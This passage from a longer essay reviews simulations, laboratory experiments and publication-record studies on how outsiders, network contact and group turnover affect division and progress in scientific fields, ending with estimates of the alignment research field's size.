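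Variety also has drawbacks. While a field explores, some researchers work on worse theories, and in medicine some patients get worse treatments. Several of the mechanisms that maintain variety also cause lasting polarisation if they are too strong. On rugged landscapes, a field may need to pursue an option that is worse for now because it leads to a better one. The right amount of variety therefore depends on the shape of the problem, which researchers at the frontier usually don't know.

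### Where outsiders would come in

Most of these simulations keep the same scientists throughout. *Social Dynamics of Science* (Sun, Kaur and colleagues, 2012) adds new ones over time. Each new author writes a first paper with a randomly chosen existing author, and sometimes with that person's collaborators, and takes on the paper's main topic. A field splits if its authors form two groups that write mostly among themselves, and two fields merge if their authors write enough papers together. The model does not include discoveries. With three settings tuned to real data, it reproduced patterns such as the number of papers per author and the number of authors per field fairly well, but it produced too many authors who worked in many disciplines.

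Fields could divide simply because of who works with whom. But the model's newcomers are more like apprentices than outsiders, since they bring no discipline of their own. To represent physicists moving into biology, the model would need newcomers who already have a topic and collaborators when they arrive.

The other models would need an interpretation too, because none of the modellers set out to study recruitment from other disciplines.

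| Model | What an outsider could add | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Balietti and colleagues | An independent approach whose errors help to cancel other people's | The outsider is beyond everyone's radius and starts another cluster |
| Kitcher | Work on a neglected method | One person is too few to make the method productive |
| Zollman | A different opening opinion, which keeps the better method under test | The outsider is both hard to persuade and poorly connected |
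| O'Connor and Weatherall | Evidence about an option that others have given up | The others distrust it because the outsider's views are so different |
| Landscape models | A starting point near a different peak | Everyone copies the leader before exploring further |

How much a newcomer helps depends on the method they use, which is hard to infer from the name of their discipline. In the example with 20 chemists all using X-rays, one more X-ray specialist would raise the chance of success by less than 0.2 percentage points, while one model-builder would raise it by 5.4. If a method needs a critical mass of users, a group that arrives together may achieve something that the same people arriving one at a time would not. Delbrück's course at Cold Spring Harbor may have had some of this effect, since it gave each year's newcomers a shared method and people to use it with.

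Counting schools can also mislead when they study different things. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) models scientists who specialise in different parts of the world, so it measures diversity only among those who work on the same phenomena. By that standard, an outsider who brings a theory of a new subject has not added a rival school, roughly as Kuhn's postscript would suggest.

Wentworth's separate community of physicists would have features that help in some of these models and hurt in others. If enough physicists arrived together, they might reach a critical mass. But if they kept to their own venues and shared his low opinion of mainstream work, they would come close to Zollman's harmful combination of little contact and opinions that are hard to shift. Continuing to read and test mainstream results would reduce this risk, but more reading would not help if they dismissed those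 results because of who produced them.

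## Experiments with groups that solve problems

Simulated scientists follow the modeller's rules, so several teams have run laboratory experiments with volunteers, who decide for themselves whom to copy and when to try something new. The teams put them into similar networks, gave them a puzzle, and varied who could see whose attempts.

### Searching a map

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online games with groups of 16 people. Each group searched a map with one highest-scoring spot and several lower peaks where players could settle too soon. In each of 15 rounds, every player chose a spot and learned its score. Players also saw the spots three others had chosen and the scores they got, and could copy those choices exactly.

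Every player always had three neighbours, but Mason and Watts arranged the links in eight different ways. Two players were on average 2.2 links apart in the most compact network and 3.87 in the most spread-out, so news of a good spot spread more slowly there. A 2007 simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman had suggested that spread-out networks would do better on hard problems because people would explore for longer. In the experiment, groups in the compact networks earned more, even on maps that were supposed to favour spread-out ones.

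The result is less firm than the number of games suggests. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalysed 232 of the games. If each game counts as a separate observation, a relationship this strong would appear by chance about 1 per cent of the time. But there were only eight networks, and when the paper compared the eight network averages instead, the figure rose to about 8 per cent.

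Mason (2011) also described a social dilemma in the game. A player earned more by returning to a good spot that someone had already found, but the group did better if people kept exploring. Kitcher's chemists faced much the same problem when they all chose X-rays.

### Two lines of invention

A player on Mason and Watts's map could jump to the highest peak from anywhere. Researchers can rarely jump straight to the best result, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) describes a game with that kind of dependence. In the game, 144 students worked in groups of six, and each had 72 attempts to invent a remedy for an imaginary virus.

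Each remedy combined three ingredients from a starting stock of six, with repeats allowed. The six were split into two hidden types, each with ingredients worth 6, 8 and 10. The computer added up the three values, doubled the total if the ingredients were all different, and halved it if the remedy mixed the types. The best remedy of a single type scored (6 + 8 + 10) × 2 = 48, and the best mixed remedy scored 28.

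Two remedies, one for each type, were worth 48 points. One gave the player a new ingredient, A1, and the other gave B1, and each new ingredient opened a line of better remedies. The A line led to A2 and A3, and the B line to B2 and B3. Going further on either line required A3 and B3 together.

In half the groups, after each attempt, every student saw what the other five had made. In the other half, the students worked in three separate pairs for the first 36 attempts. Then, one at a time, each student joined another pair for three attempts and returned to their own.

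The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but they made their best remedy after an average of only 35 attempts and didn't improve on it afterward. Six of the twelve found A3 and four found B3, but none found both. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups found both, and all seven then combined them. If contact had made no difference, the chance of all seven successes being in the partly connected groups would have been about 1 in 440.

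Students copied success quickly, taking up a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery in almost 70 per cent of cases. Once a whole group was well along one line, nobody started on the other, because doing so would have meant much lower scores for a while. Separation made a second line more likely but did not guarantee one. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to choose the same line. In the other two, the pairs began on different lines, but the weaker pairs saw something better during a visit and dropped their own line before it reached the third level.

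Derex and Boyd designed the game so that no single line could be enough, so it shows how constant contact can prevent a combination, but not how often real problems need one. Learning was also unrealistically easy, since a player could look up another player's recipe with a click. Derex and Boyd point out that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory lose skills and invent more slowly, so they expect the best level of contact to be between isolation and constant contact. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) concluded in a follow-up, *Divide and conquer*, that cultural accumulation is greatest when a population is separated to an intermediate degree.

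### Contact that comes and goes

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, had people in groups of three look for the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map, and varied how often they saw one another's routes. The puzzle is hard because many routes are better than any similar route but are still not the best. Each player had 17 rounds of 50 seconds to improve a route. In some groups, members saw one another's latest routes in every round. In others they never did, and in the rest they saw them only in every third round, starting with the fourth.

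| When players saw each other's routes | Trials in which someone found the shortest route | Different routes tried by a group, on average | Trials solved when the computer also stored each player's best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Constant contact helped the weaker players, who could copy a better route, so the average route was shorter than in groups with no contact. But groups in constant contact found the best route least often. Groups with intermittent contact had average routes as short as those of groups in constant contact, and they found the best route about as often as isolated groups did. Their lead over isolated groups, 48.3 to 44.1 per cent, was small enough to be due to chance. Their lead over groups in constant contact was statistically significant after Bernstein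 and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the maps and the players' ability.

Even the leading player in a group improved more after seeing the others' routes, even though those routes were no better than the leader's own. A poor route can contain a good stretch that the leader has missed. In an interview for Boston University's *Taking a Breather from Teamwork Produces the Best Results at Work*, one of the researchers said that players could copy a promising part "even if the rest of the solution was garbage". Similarly, Lavoisier adopted Priestley's method of producing oxygen but rejected his chemical theory.

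The last column of the table comes from trials in which players could reload their own best route with a single click. With this option, they tried 20 to 29 per cent fewer different routes, and the advantage of intermittent contact disappeared. Time apart helps only if people use it to explore, so a school that spent that time refining its best existing result would probably gain little from it.

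### What people can do with someone else's answer

In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) tested people with some professional skill and found the opposite of what Mason and Watts had found. They recruited 180 data scientists for eight trials. In each trial, two groups worked on the same data at the same time for 15 rounds. One problem was to predict a company's weekly sales by choosing which of 14 variables to include in a statistical model, with 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible models. In one group, everyone saw the four best results from the whole group. In the other, people saw only the results of their four nearest neighbours.

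After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69 per cent better than in the groups with slower networks. By the end, the best model in the slower groups beat the best model in the fully connected groups in all eight trials, by 20 per cent on average. The slower groups found the best possible model in four trials, and the fully connected groups never found it. People in both kinds of group explored equally often, but in the fully connected groups, 64 per cent of people copied the leading model in the first round, so they later explored in the same place.

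This conflicts with Mason and Watts's result less than it seems, because the two experiments had different rules for changing a solution. In Mason and Watts's experiment, a player stuck on a low peak of the map could try any other spot in the next round, but a data scientist could change only one variable at a time, and the software reversed any change that made the model worse. Copying was the only way to make a big jump, so once everyone had copied the same fairly good model, the group was stuck with it. Brackbill and Centola wanted to represent workplaces where people must show constant improvement. Alignment researchers on short grants described a similar pressure in their replies to Wentworth.

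Players also could not combine good spots on the map, because the point halfway between two peaks may be a valley. They could only go to a neighbour's good spot or search nearby, so hearing about it sooner was an advantage. In the remedy game, the best answers needed parts from two lines that took many attempts to develop. The shortest-route puzzle fell in between, because players improved their own routes but could borrow stretches of other people's. Separation therefore helped when people needed different partial answers, or when they could not easily leave a mediocre answer that everyone shared.

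However, combining can also favour close contact. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, simulated problem solvers who each had a skill that revealed certain nearby solutions. They could copy, by moving to the position of a more successful neighbour, or collaborate, by staying where they were and using their neighbours' skills to reveal solutions from there. A group arranged in a line did better than one in which everyone was connected if its members only copied, but worse if they only collaborated.

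These simulated problem solvers keep their skills however many people they talk to. Derex and Boyd's students could lose the B line through contact, because somebody had to develop it first and contact could stop that from happening. A physicist who joins another field brings training that, like the simulated skills, will survive close contact with colleagues and may be useful at once. A new research agenda that the physicist has barely begun is more like the B line, and may need some protection from the pull of more successful agendas.

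*Copy or collaborate?* also reports that well-connected groups did well if they collaborated first and copied later. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, says that networks which gradually grow denser can beat any fixed arrangement. In both cases people explore before they copy one another. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) presents a model in which slow networks outperformed fast ones when people copied the most successful person they could see, but fast networks did better than slow ones when people followed the majority.

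In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave groups of 16 people a problem that required them to find information as well as a solution. People in tightly knit clusters gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. If this holds in research, rival schools would benefit from sharing observations freely while developing their explanations separately.

In the map game, the starting points can matter more than the network. He and colleagues repeated the game with groups of 16 AI agents, all running the same OpenAI language model. Without instructions on where to begin, the agents chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. Adding one sentence that told them to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.44 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The choice among the eight networks changed it by less than 3 points.

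Compact networks gave the agents a clear advantage only when the agents started in different places. People do not all start in the same place, so we can infer little about human groups from the size of the effect. But the result is an extreme example of how fast communication can be of little use when everyone in a field has had the same training and nobody has anything different to report.

### New members

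Apart from the visits between Derex and Boyd's pairs, people in these experiments stayed in the same group throughout a puzzle. Choi and Thompson (2005) tested what happens when a group's membership changes in *Old wine in a new bottle*. In two experiments, small groups thought up ideas in a series of creative tasks. Between tasks, Choi and Thompson moved randomly chosen members between some groups and kept the others unchanged.

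The groups with new members produced more ideas, and more kinds of idea. In the second experiment, the benefit came from newcomers who had produced many ideas in an earlier task. These newcomers also made the people who had stayed more creative, so the group gained more than the newcomers' own ideas. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one newcomer joining two original members.

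The newcomers had just done a similar task in another group, and nothing suggests that they were trained differently. The experiment is therefore evidence about turnover, and only indirectly about outsiders. It also doesn't show that every newcomer helps, since the benefit depended on how productive the newcomer was.

Charlan Nemeth and Margaret Ormiston (2007) compared stable groups with groups whose entire membership had been replaced. People in the stable groups were more comfortable and thought their groups more creative, but they did not behave more creatively. According to Jarrett (2007), in *Mixing your teams up is key to group creativity*, the researchers concluded that new perspectives matter more than comfort when a group needs ideas. Their result gives some support to Kuhn's suspicion that a community without rivals will overrate its own progress.

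Rivalry between groups can change the effect of new members. In *Win or lose the battle for creativity*, Baer and colleagues gave two idea-generating tasks to 70 groups of four. They changed the membership of some groups and set up low, intermediate or high competition between groups. Groups with new members were more creative under low or high competition than under intermediate competition. Stable groups became more creative as competition rose from low to intermediate, then levelled off. The differences depended on how well group members collaborated. So a recruit who does well in a relaxed field might do less for a school that is competing for grants.

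In *Membership Matters*, Arrow and McGrath (1993) followed 22 groups of three to five people over time and gave some of them a temporary guest. Groups with a guest performed better, as did groups whose membership changed without the researchers' intervention, for example because someone was absent. A visiting researcher may therefore bring some of the benefit of a new colleague.

Evidence from real workplaces is less encouraging. A thesis at the University of South-Eastern Norway (USN) examined 224 advertising projects in the United States and found that changes in membership reduced what a team collectively knew, which made its work less creative. The study was not an experiment, and teams already in trouble may be more likely to change members. But laboratory groups have worked together too briefly to have much shared knowledge to lose, which could explain why they seem to gain from changes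 that hurt established teams. A young field may likewise lose less than a mature one when newcomers arrive, although a school within it could still lose a lot.

### Without an agreed score

All 17 rounds of the shortest-route puzzle took at most 14 minutes and 10 seconds, and the 72 attempts in the remedy game took about 36 minutes. The data scientists could earn up to 10 dollars. The students who gave up the B line had spent a few minutes on it, whereas a researcher who gives up an approach may lose years of training, a reputation and perhaps a job. Researchers are therefore less likely than students to abandon a promising line too early, but also less likely to abandon a bad one or to combine their work with a rival's.

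Participants in all the network experiments also had a score. A student who knew nothing about the B line could see at once that a remedy made with B3 was better. Alignment researchers have no such score. Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt write in *Team Network and Performance* that research has established how networks affect work on problems with a defined set of solutions, but that the best network for an ill-defined problem is unknown. Most problems in a preparadigmatic field are ill-defined in this sense.

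In some experiments, people settled on the same solution too early because everyone could see who had the best score and copy them. The score also helped separated groups when they met again, because they could tell which of the others' results were worth adopting. In a field without an agreed score, researchers might still copy one another too soon by following money, prestige or whatever method the largest employers use, and they would find it harder to recognise what is useful in a rival school's work. Separation would therefore probably be less useful in such a field than in the experiments. Wentworth's separate community of physicists would be isolated like Derex and Boyd's pairs, but might gain much less from contact with other groups.

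*Collective minds*, a review of research on social networks and group thinking, suggests that full contact within a group may help people's memories and beliefs converge, while partial contact helps inventions accumulate. A young field needs both agreement and invention, so the best arrangement for producing ideas may not be the best one for reaching a paradigm.

The finding that groups settle on one approach should carry over fairly well to science. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked people in networks to guess numbers and showed them their neighbours' guesses and scores. People in a group tended to converge on similar answers even when a different answer scored equally well, so the agreement must have come from their contact with each other. Similar contact between researchers could help a school form around a method that is no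 better than its rivals.

Choi and Thompson counted ideas and kinds of idea, so their result does not depend on a correct answer either. We can reasonably expect productive newcomers to widen the range of ideas in a field that has no agreed score. But having more ideas is not progress in itself, and the experiment did not test whether groups with new members later agreed on which ideas were best.

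The benefit of working apart and then comparing results is the hardest to carry over, because researchers need some way to check what other groups have found. They may not need to agree on a theory first, as the phage treaty showed. Rival alignment groups could perhaps make a similar agreement about a narrow question, such as whether a method finds a fault that another team has hidden in an AI model. They would still have to argue about whether these planted faults resemble the ones they worry about.

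## What publication records show about newcomers and agreement

Publication records cover decades of researchers' work, whereas laboratory puzzles last minutes. Every paper lists its authors and the earlier work it cites, so a large database shows who has worked with whom and who has cited whom. Many studies use *co-authorship networks*, in which each point is a researcher and a link joins two people who have written a paper together. A *connected component* is a set of researchers in which a chain of co-authors links every member to every other. A field can consist of many small components or have one large component that contains most of its members.

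### Newcomers and repeat partnerships

In *Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance* (2005), Guimerà, Uzzi and colleagues studied how the way people form teams determines whether a field has many small clusters of collaborators or one large one. They took many small clusters as a sign of isolated schools of thought, and one large cluster as a sign of an "invisible college", the web of contacts that links scientists at different universities.

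Their simulation forms teams one at a time. Each place goes to an *incumbent*, someone who has already been in a team, with probability *p*, and otherwise to a newcomer. When a team that already has an incumbent adds another, the model picks a past partner of someone in the team with probability *q*, and otherwise picks any incumbent at random. People who stay inactive for long enough drop out of the network.

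A team of only newcomers starts a new island, and a team with one incumbent enlarges an existing one. A team can join islands together only if it has incumbents from at least two of them. For teams of four, the chance of each kind of team follows from *p*. The last column describes what Guimerà and colleagues saw in their simulations when *q* was 0.5.

| Chance that a place goes to an incumbent (*p*) | No incumbents | One incumbent | Two or more | Resulting network |
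|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.6% | 29.2% | 5.2% | Many small clusters |
| 0.3 | 24.0% | 41.2% | 34.8% | A large cluster shaped like a branching chain |
| 0.6 | 2.6% | 15.4% | 82.1% | A dense cluster containing almost everyone |

The large cluster appears suddenly as *p* rises past a tipping point. If incumbents prefer past partners (a high *q*), the tipping point is higher, because past partners already belong to the same island. Larger teams lower it, because they are more likely to include a second incumbent.

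In this model, a wave of newcomers can keep a field divided by working mainly with each other, even if they bring no unusual ideas. They can also unite it later, since a newcomer who has worked with one group becomes an incumbent and may join a team from another group.

Guimerà and colleagues estimated *p* and *q* for four sciences between 1955 and 2004, and for the people who wrote, directed and produced Broadway musicals.

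| Field | Places filled by incumbents (*p*) | Preference for past partners (*q*) | People in the largest component | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadway musicals | 52% | 77% | 70% | 80% |
| Social psychology | 56% | 78% | 68% | 67% |
| Economics | 57% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| Ecology | 59% | 76% | 75% | 84% |
| Astronomy | 76% | 82% | 92% | 98% |

Each of the five fields had one large component, but only astronomy was far from the tipping point. According to the model, a moderate rise in the share of newcomers could break up the large components of the other four. This remains a prediction, because Guimerà and colleagues did not observe such a breakup.

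A large component shows that people work together, but they can do that without sharing a theory. The Broadway artists in the table, for example, were nearly as well connected as the ecologists, although a musical has no right answer for them to agree on.

Guimerà and colleagues also compared journals within each science. In economics, ecology and social psychology, journals whose papers were cited more tended to publish work by teams with more incumbents and fewer repeat partnerships. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had an estimated *p* of 0.56, and 75 per cent of its authors were in one component. For the less cited *Journal of Social Psychology*, the figures were 0.32 and 5 per cent. They found no such relationship in astronomy.

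One interpretation is that good teams bring together experienced people who have not worked together before. That would fit Choi and Thompson's experiment, where the newcomers had just practised a similar task in another group. But prestigious journals may simply attract established researchers. The comparison also used a separate network for each journal, so a veteran publishing in a journal for the first time counted as a newcomer. And the model was much less accurate for journals than for whole fields. It predicted that 2 per cent of authors in the *American Economic Review* would be in the largest component, but the true figure was 27 per cent. Researchers below the supposed tipping point can therefore be much less scattered than the model implies.

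### When a growing field joins up

The sciences in that study were already established. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) followed eight fields from their beginnings, including string theory, quantum computing and the study of prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease. The fields that succeeded began as scattered groups and later formed a network that linked most of their authors through coauthorship. Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature, never formed such a network.

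*The dynamics of scientific discovery*, a project report by Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), gives the measurements in more detail. They found that the number of co-authorship links in a field grows roughly as *A* × *N*^α, where *N* is the number of authors and *A* is a constant. Each doubling of the number of authors therefore multiplies links per author by 2^(α−1), so links per author stay the same if α is 1 and rise if it is more than 1. For cosmological inflation, the study of a rapid expansion in the early universe, α is 1.38, so each doubling brings 30 per cent more links per author.

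*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) left out cold fusion, added two larger fields, and estimated how many authors each field had when it joined up. The table combines these estimates with the 2008 figure for cold fusion.

| Field | Extra links per author with each doubling | Authors when the field joined up |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 4% | 18 |
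| Prions | 9% | 61 |
| Cosmological inflation | 30% | 114 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 13% | 157 |
| Quantum computing | 16% | 171 |
| Cosmic strings | 16% | 228 |
| String theory | 28% | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 28% | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 21% | 6,285 |
| Cold fusion | None | Never |

No particular number of people is enough to unite a field. Cold fusion never united, though it had 1,637 authors in all and eight of the other nine fields united with fewer. Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute this to the lack of a solid experimental or conceptual result that people could share.

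The timing in the other fields supports the same conclusion. Before 1994–95, quantum computing had no unified framework, and it grew a little without becoming more connected. Collaboration on prions and string theory became more connected after new ideas had changed those subjects. In these cases, people seem to have started working together because somebody had produced something worth working on, which is roughly the order Kuhn described. Connected collaboration may therefore be a result of success. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that more contact between scientists could speed up discovery, but for that to work, collaboration would have to be at least partly a cause of success.

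Cold fusion is also only one case, and its failure was known before the study began. Many scientists may have avoided the field because of its reputation, which would have kept the network sparse whatever the merits of the work.

Researchers in a field can also become more connected for reasons unrelated to discovery. The 2008 report suggests that postdoctoral researchers connect others within a field because they change institutions every few years and write papers at each one. Postdoctoral posts last about a third longer in biomedicine than in physics, which might explain why links per author grew more slowly in the biomedical fields. The report calls this hypothesis preliminary. If it is right, a newcomer who moves between rival groups may do more to connect them than one who stays in one group, even if nobody changes their mind.

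### Established fields that never join up

In *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, Citron and Way (2018) tested the pattern on many more fields. They took 189,000 preprints in condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, and used a program to sort them into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, without any information about the authors.

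In 22 topics, the co-authorship network went through three stages. Small groups formed first, then joined in a loose, tree-like chain, and finally grew so many cross-links that the typical distance between two authors fell. Another 17 topics had a large connected group of authors that was still loosely linked, and 9 had little or no sign of such a group. *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution* (Lee, Goh and colleagues, 2010) had earlier described the same three stages in theoretical physics.

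Few people would call these 9 topics failed sciences. One was the mechanical properties of materials, which did form a dense component when Citron and Way used a larger database with better coverage of experimental work. Ten experimental topics changed in this way, because the first database had left out many of the papers that connected researchers. Citron and Way add that research groups collaborate less in some fields than in others, so a field without a dense component isn't necessarily immature.

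The results also depend on how long a coauthorship counts as a link. Most of these studies treat two people who wrote one paper together in 1995 as connected forever. When Citron and Way deleted links after two or five years without another joint paper, large components formed much more slowly or not at all. Quantum computing stayed connected even with a five-year limit, because its researchers kept publishing with the same coauthors. In another topic, the large component formed and then began to split into smaller ones.

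Paper counts also depend on where a study draws the boundary of a field. The 2008 report counts 30,521 papers on carbon nanotubes up to 2005, while the 2015 paper counts only 13,500 up to 2011. For H5N1 influenza, the 2008 report counts 604 papers and the 2015 paper counts 86,885. The two studies report the same growth exponent for each field, so the pattern may not depend on the boundary. But such large differences make the exact sizes in the table above hard to trust.

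### Reading agreement from citations

Co-authors agree at least enough to publish together, but citations cover many more relationships, including those between people who have never met. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, used citations to judge, without asking experts, whether a scientific question was settled. They tested the method on questions with known answers, such as whether smoking causes cancer (yes) and whether coffee does (no). As scientists came to agree, divisions within the citation network accounted for less of its overall structure.

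Their method builds on *modularity*, a measure of how sharply a network divides into communities. It is the share of links that stay inside communities, minus the share expected to do so if links were random. For *k* communities of equal size, with equal numbers of links, the expected share is 1/*k*. A field split into two communities that never cite each other therefore scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A field of ten communities that send 40 per cent of their citations to other communities gets the same score, 0.6 − 1/10 = 0.5, despite the exchange between its communities.

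*Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two HIV/AIDS journals, warns that modularity reflects both the number of communities and how separate they are. The study linked articles that cited the same sources and found that modularity generally rose between 1988 and 2008, so researchers were moving into more distinct communities. During the same years, HIV research produced combination treatments that keep patients alive for decades, so the divisions can't have stopped progress. Virologists and prevention researchers may cite different work because they do different jobs, not because they are rivals in Kuhn's sense. Modularity also fell sharply after the journals introduced discipline-like labels for articles in 1999, so the way editors organise a journal may also affect the score.

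Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark raised a more basic objection in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012). Shwed and Bearman had treated a citation as a positive tie and a lack of citations as disagreement, but researchers also cite work in order to attack it. Nollet's book of counterexamples to Franklin would count as a positive tie between their schools. Two schools that argue constantly could therefore look more united than two specialities that have no dispute but don't cite each other.

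*Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman's reply to these critics, restated the patterns they had found by following arguments over time. Research on climate change moved in a spiral, in which answers quickly raised new questions in new areas. Smoking research in the 1950s moved in a cycle, returning to the same questions. Work on autism and vaccines stayed flat, because scientists were responding to outside critics whose objections had no bearing on the science. These patterns are more informative than a single score. A young field with many divisions might be in a spiral, where researchers settle disputes and move on to new ones, or in a cycle, where the same disputes continue.

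Even a perfect measure of citation would miss part of what Kuhn meant by a school. Electrochemists could use the same procedures and cite the same results while disagreeing about the central question of what happened to a particle of water. Conversely, researchers who share a method from a textbook may no longer cite anyone for it.

### A field can be too large without being divided

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans describe a drawback of growth that is unrelated to competing schools. They analysed about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers each year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well known, and the list of the most cited papers changed less. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published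 about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

Chu and Evans think people with too much to read fall back on work they already know. A new idea then has trouble gaining attention gradually, because so many others appear at once. Entrants could slow a field in this way even if they all joined its leading school. The result is similar to what happened in the laboratory groups where everyone copied the same early leader, but the cause here is a shortage of attention.

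The finding is stronger evidence about attention than about progress. A stable list of famous papers might mean that a field is stuck, or that it is building on sound foundations, as Kuhn would expect of normal science. The finding also comes from comparisons with very large fields. A field with a few hundred researchers could instead have too few people to test each idea.

### Disruption without progress

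Part of Chu and Evans's evidence is that new papers in large fields are less likely to disrupt earlier work. Other researchers have used similar measures of disruption to argue that science as a whole is slowing down. The usual measure, the CD index, is based on what later papers cite. Let *a* be the number that cite a given paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. The index is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*). It ranges from −1, for a paper that consolidates earlier work, to 1, for one that displaces it.

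*Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* (Newig, Rose and colleagues, 2026) argues that fragmentation can produce a high score on the disruption index. Suppose a paper gives an old idea a new name, and ten members of the new school cite it, but only two of them also cite the older work. If nobody else cites either, the score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If a rival school carries on with the old idea and publishes ten papers citing only the older work, the score is still (8 − 2)/20 = 0.3. Both scores count as disruption, although the old idea has been neither refuted nor abandoned.

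Other papers can get misleadingly high scores because their authors leave out relevant earlier work, or cite a famous paper mainly to show which camp they belong to. A good review can also score highly because people cite it instead of the studies it sums up, even though summing up earlier work is highly cumulative. Newig and colleagues offer these explanations as hypotheses and suggest tests for some of them, but do not run the tests.

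The historical scores partly support their doubts. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score fell from 0.54 to 0.04 in the social sciences, and from 0.20 to 0.00 in the life sciences. The social sciences had the highest average throughout, but social scientists often complain that nothing accumulates in their fields, so the high scores probably don't mean that these fields were making the fastest progress. Citation databases also miss many of the books that social scientists cite, which inflates the scores.

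Newig and colleagues prefer to ask separately whether a piece of research disrupts or consolidates earlier work, and whether it adds to a shared body of knowledge or to a fragment. Watson and Crick's model of DNA disrupted earlier work and added to shared knowledge, because it refuted a rival model that other scientists could compare with it. A school that refines its own theory without engaging with anyone else consolidates earlier work but leaves the field fragmented. By this standard, an outsider can overturn a field's beliefs without fragmenting the field, as long as the people who held those beliefs can check the result.

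Newig and colleagues see much of social science as fragmented, and blame this partly on journals and employers that reward novelty. A reader of Soares made a similar complaint about the forums where alignment researchers publish. The remedies Newig and colleagues propose include common research questions, shared definitions of variables, open data and systematic reviews, all of which can leave room for several theories. The phage treaty worked on a similar principle. But they also acknowledge that social phenomena vary with time and place. The difficulty of the subject may cause both the fragmentation and the slow progress, in which case common definitions would have a limited effect.

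They suggest that economics may be an exception to this fragmentation. Yet of the five fields Guimerà and colleagues studied, economics had the smallest share of its people in its largest connected group of collaborators. Economists may share theories and methods without writing papers together. People can also collaborate without sharing a theory, as Broadway's artists did when they wrote musicals. Co-authorship networks are therefore weak evidence about schools of thought, but good evidence about who has had the chance to learn from whom.

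### Which newcomers are outsiders?

None of these studies of collaboration covers what newcomers did before they arrived. In the ecology data, a doctoral student and a physicist with 30 years' experience would both count as newcomers when they published their first ecology papers. Freeman's count of citations between physicists and social scientists does separate outsiders from the existing community, but only for research on one problem.

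In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin examined what happened to small areas of the life sciences when an eminent researcher died early. Afterwards, the researcher's collaborators published less in the area, while other people published more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. This suggests that established leaders can discourage useful entrants without meaning to. However, these newcomers were outsiders only in the sense that they had not worked with the dead researcher, and many were probably trained in the same discipline.

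In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers move from their previous work. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had on average, and this penalty had grown over five decades. The penalty is compatible with newcomers opening up areas that leaders had kept closed, because a few long moves may do this while most disappoint. An average would also obscure a success like Delbrück's among many physicists who moved into biology without success.

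Both studies judge newcomers largely by how often people cite them, which doesn't show whether newcomers divide a field. Testing that would require recording each entrant's original discipline and checking whether groups with different assumptions later used the entrant's results, or only the entrant's own circle did.

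## How divided alignment research is

Counts of alignment researchers show how fast the field has grown but not how many of its members are outsiders, because they do not record where people trained. In 2022 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time researchers worked on technical AI safety, a slightly wider category that includes alignment. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the number at about 600, with another 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy.

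The 2025 figure covers 67 active technical organisations, with an average of about nine people each. McAleese looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess at each one's headcount. A reader noticed that the new edition also raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true total might be 1.5 to 2 times as high. University researchers who study safety without calling it that are especially easy to miss.

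In McAleese's fitted curve, the number of people in the field grows by 21 per cent a year. That rate is probably too low, because the curve counts each organisation's present staff from the day it was founded, which inflates the early years. If growth had continued at 21 per cent, the field would have had about 730 people in 2026. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the MATS training programme alone then had about 120 fellows in each cohort, though not all fellows stay in the field.

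The total also depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. McAleese counts 15 people at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. But *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the firm Arb Research, estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" alone, improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting the model in response to its outputs. Most of them belong to the teams that prepare commercial models for release. If all of them count as alignment researchers, this one approach employs almost as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field.

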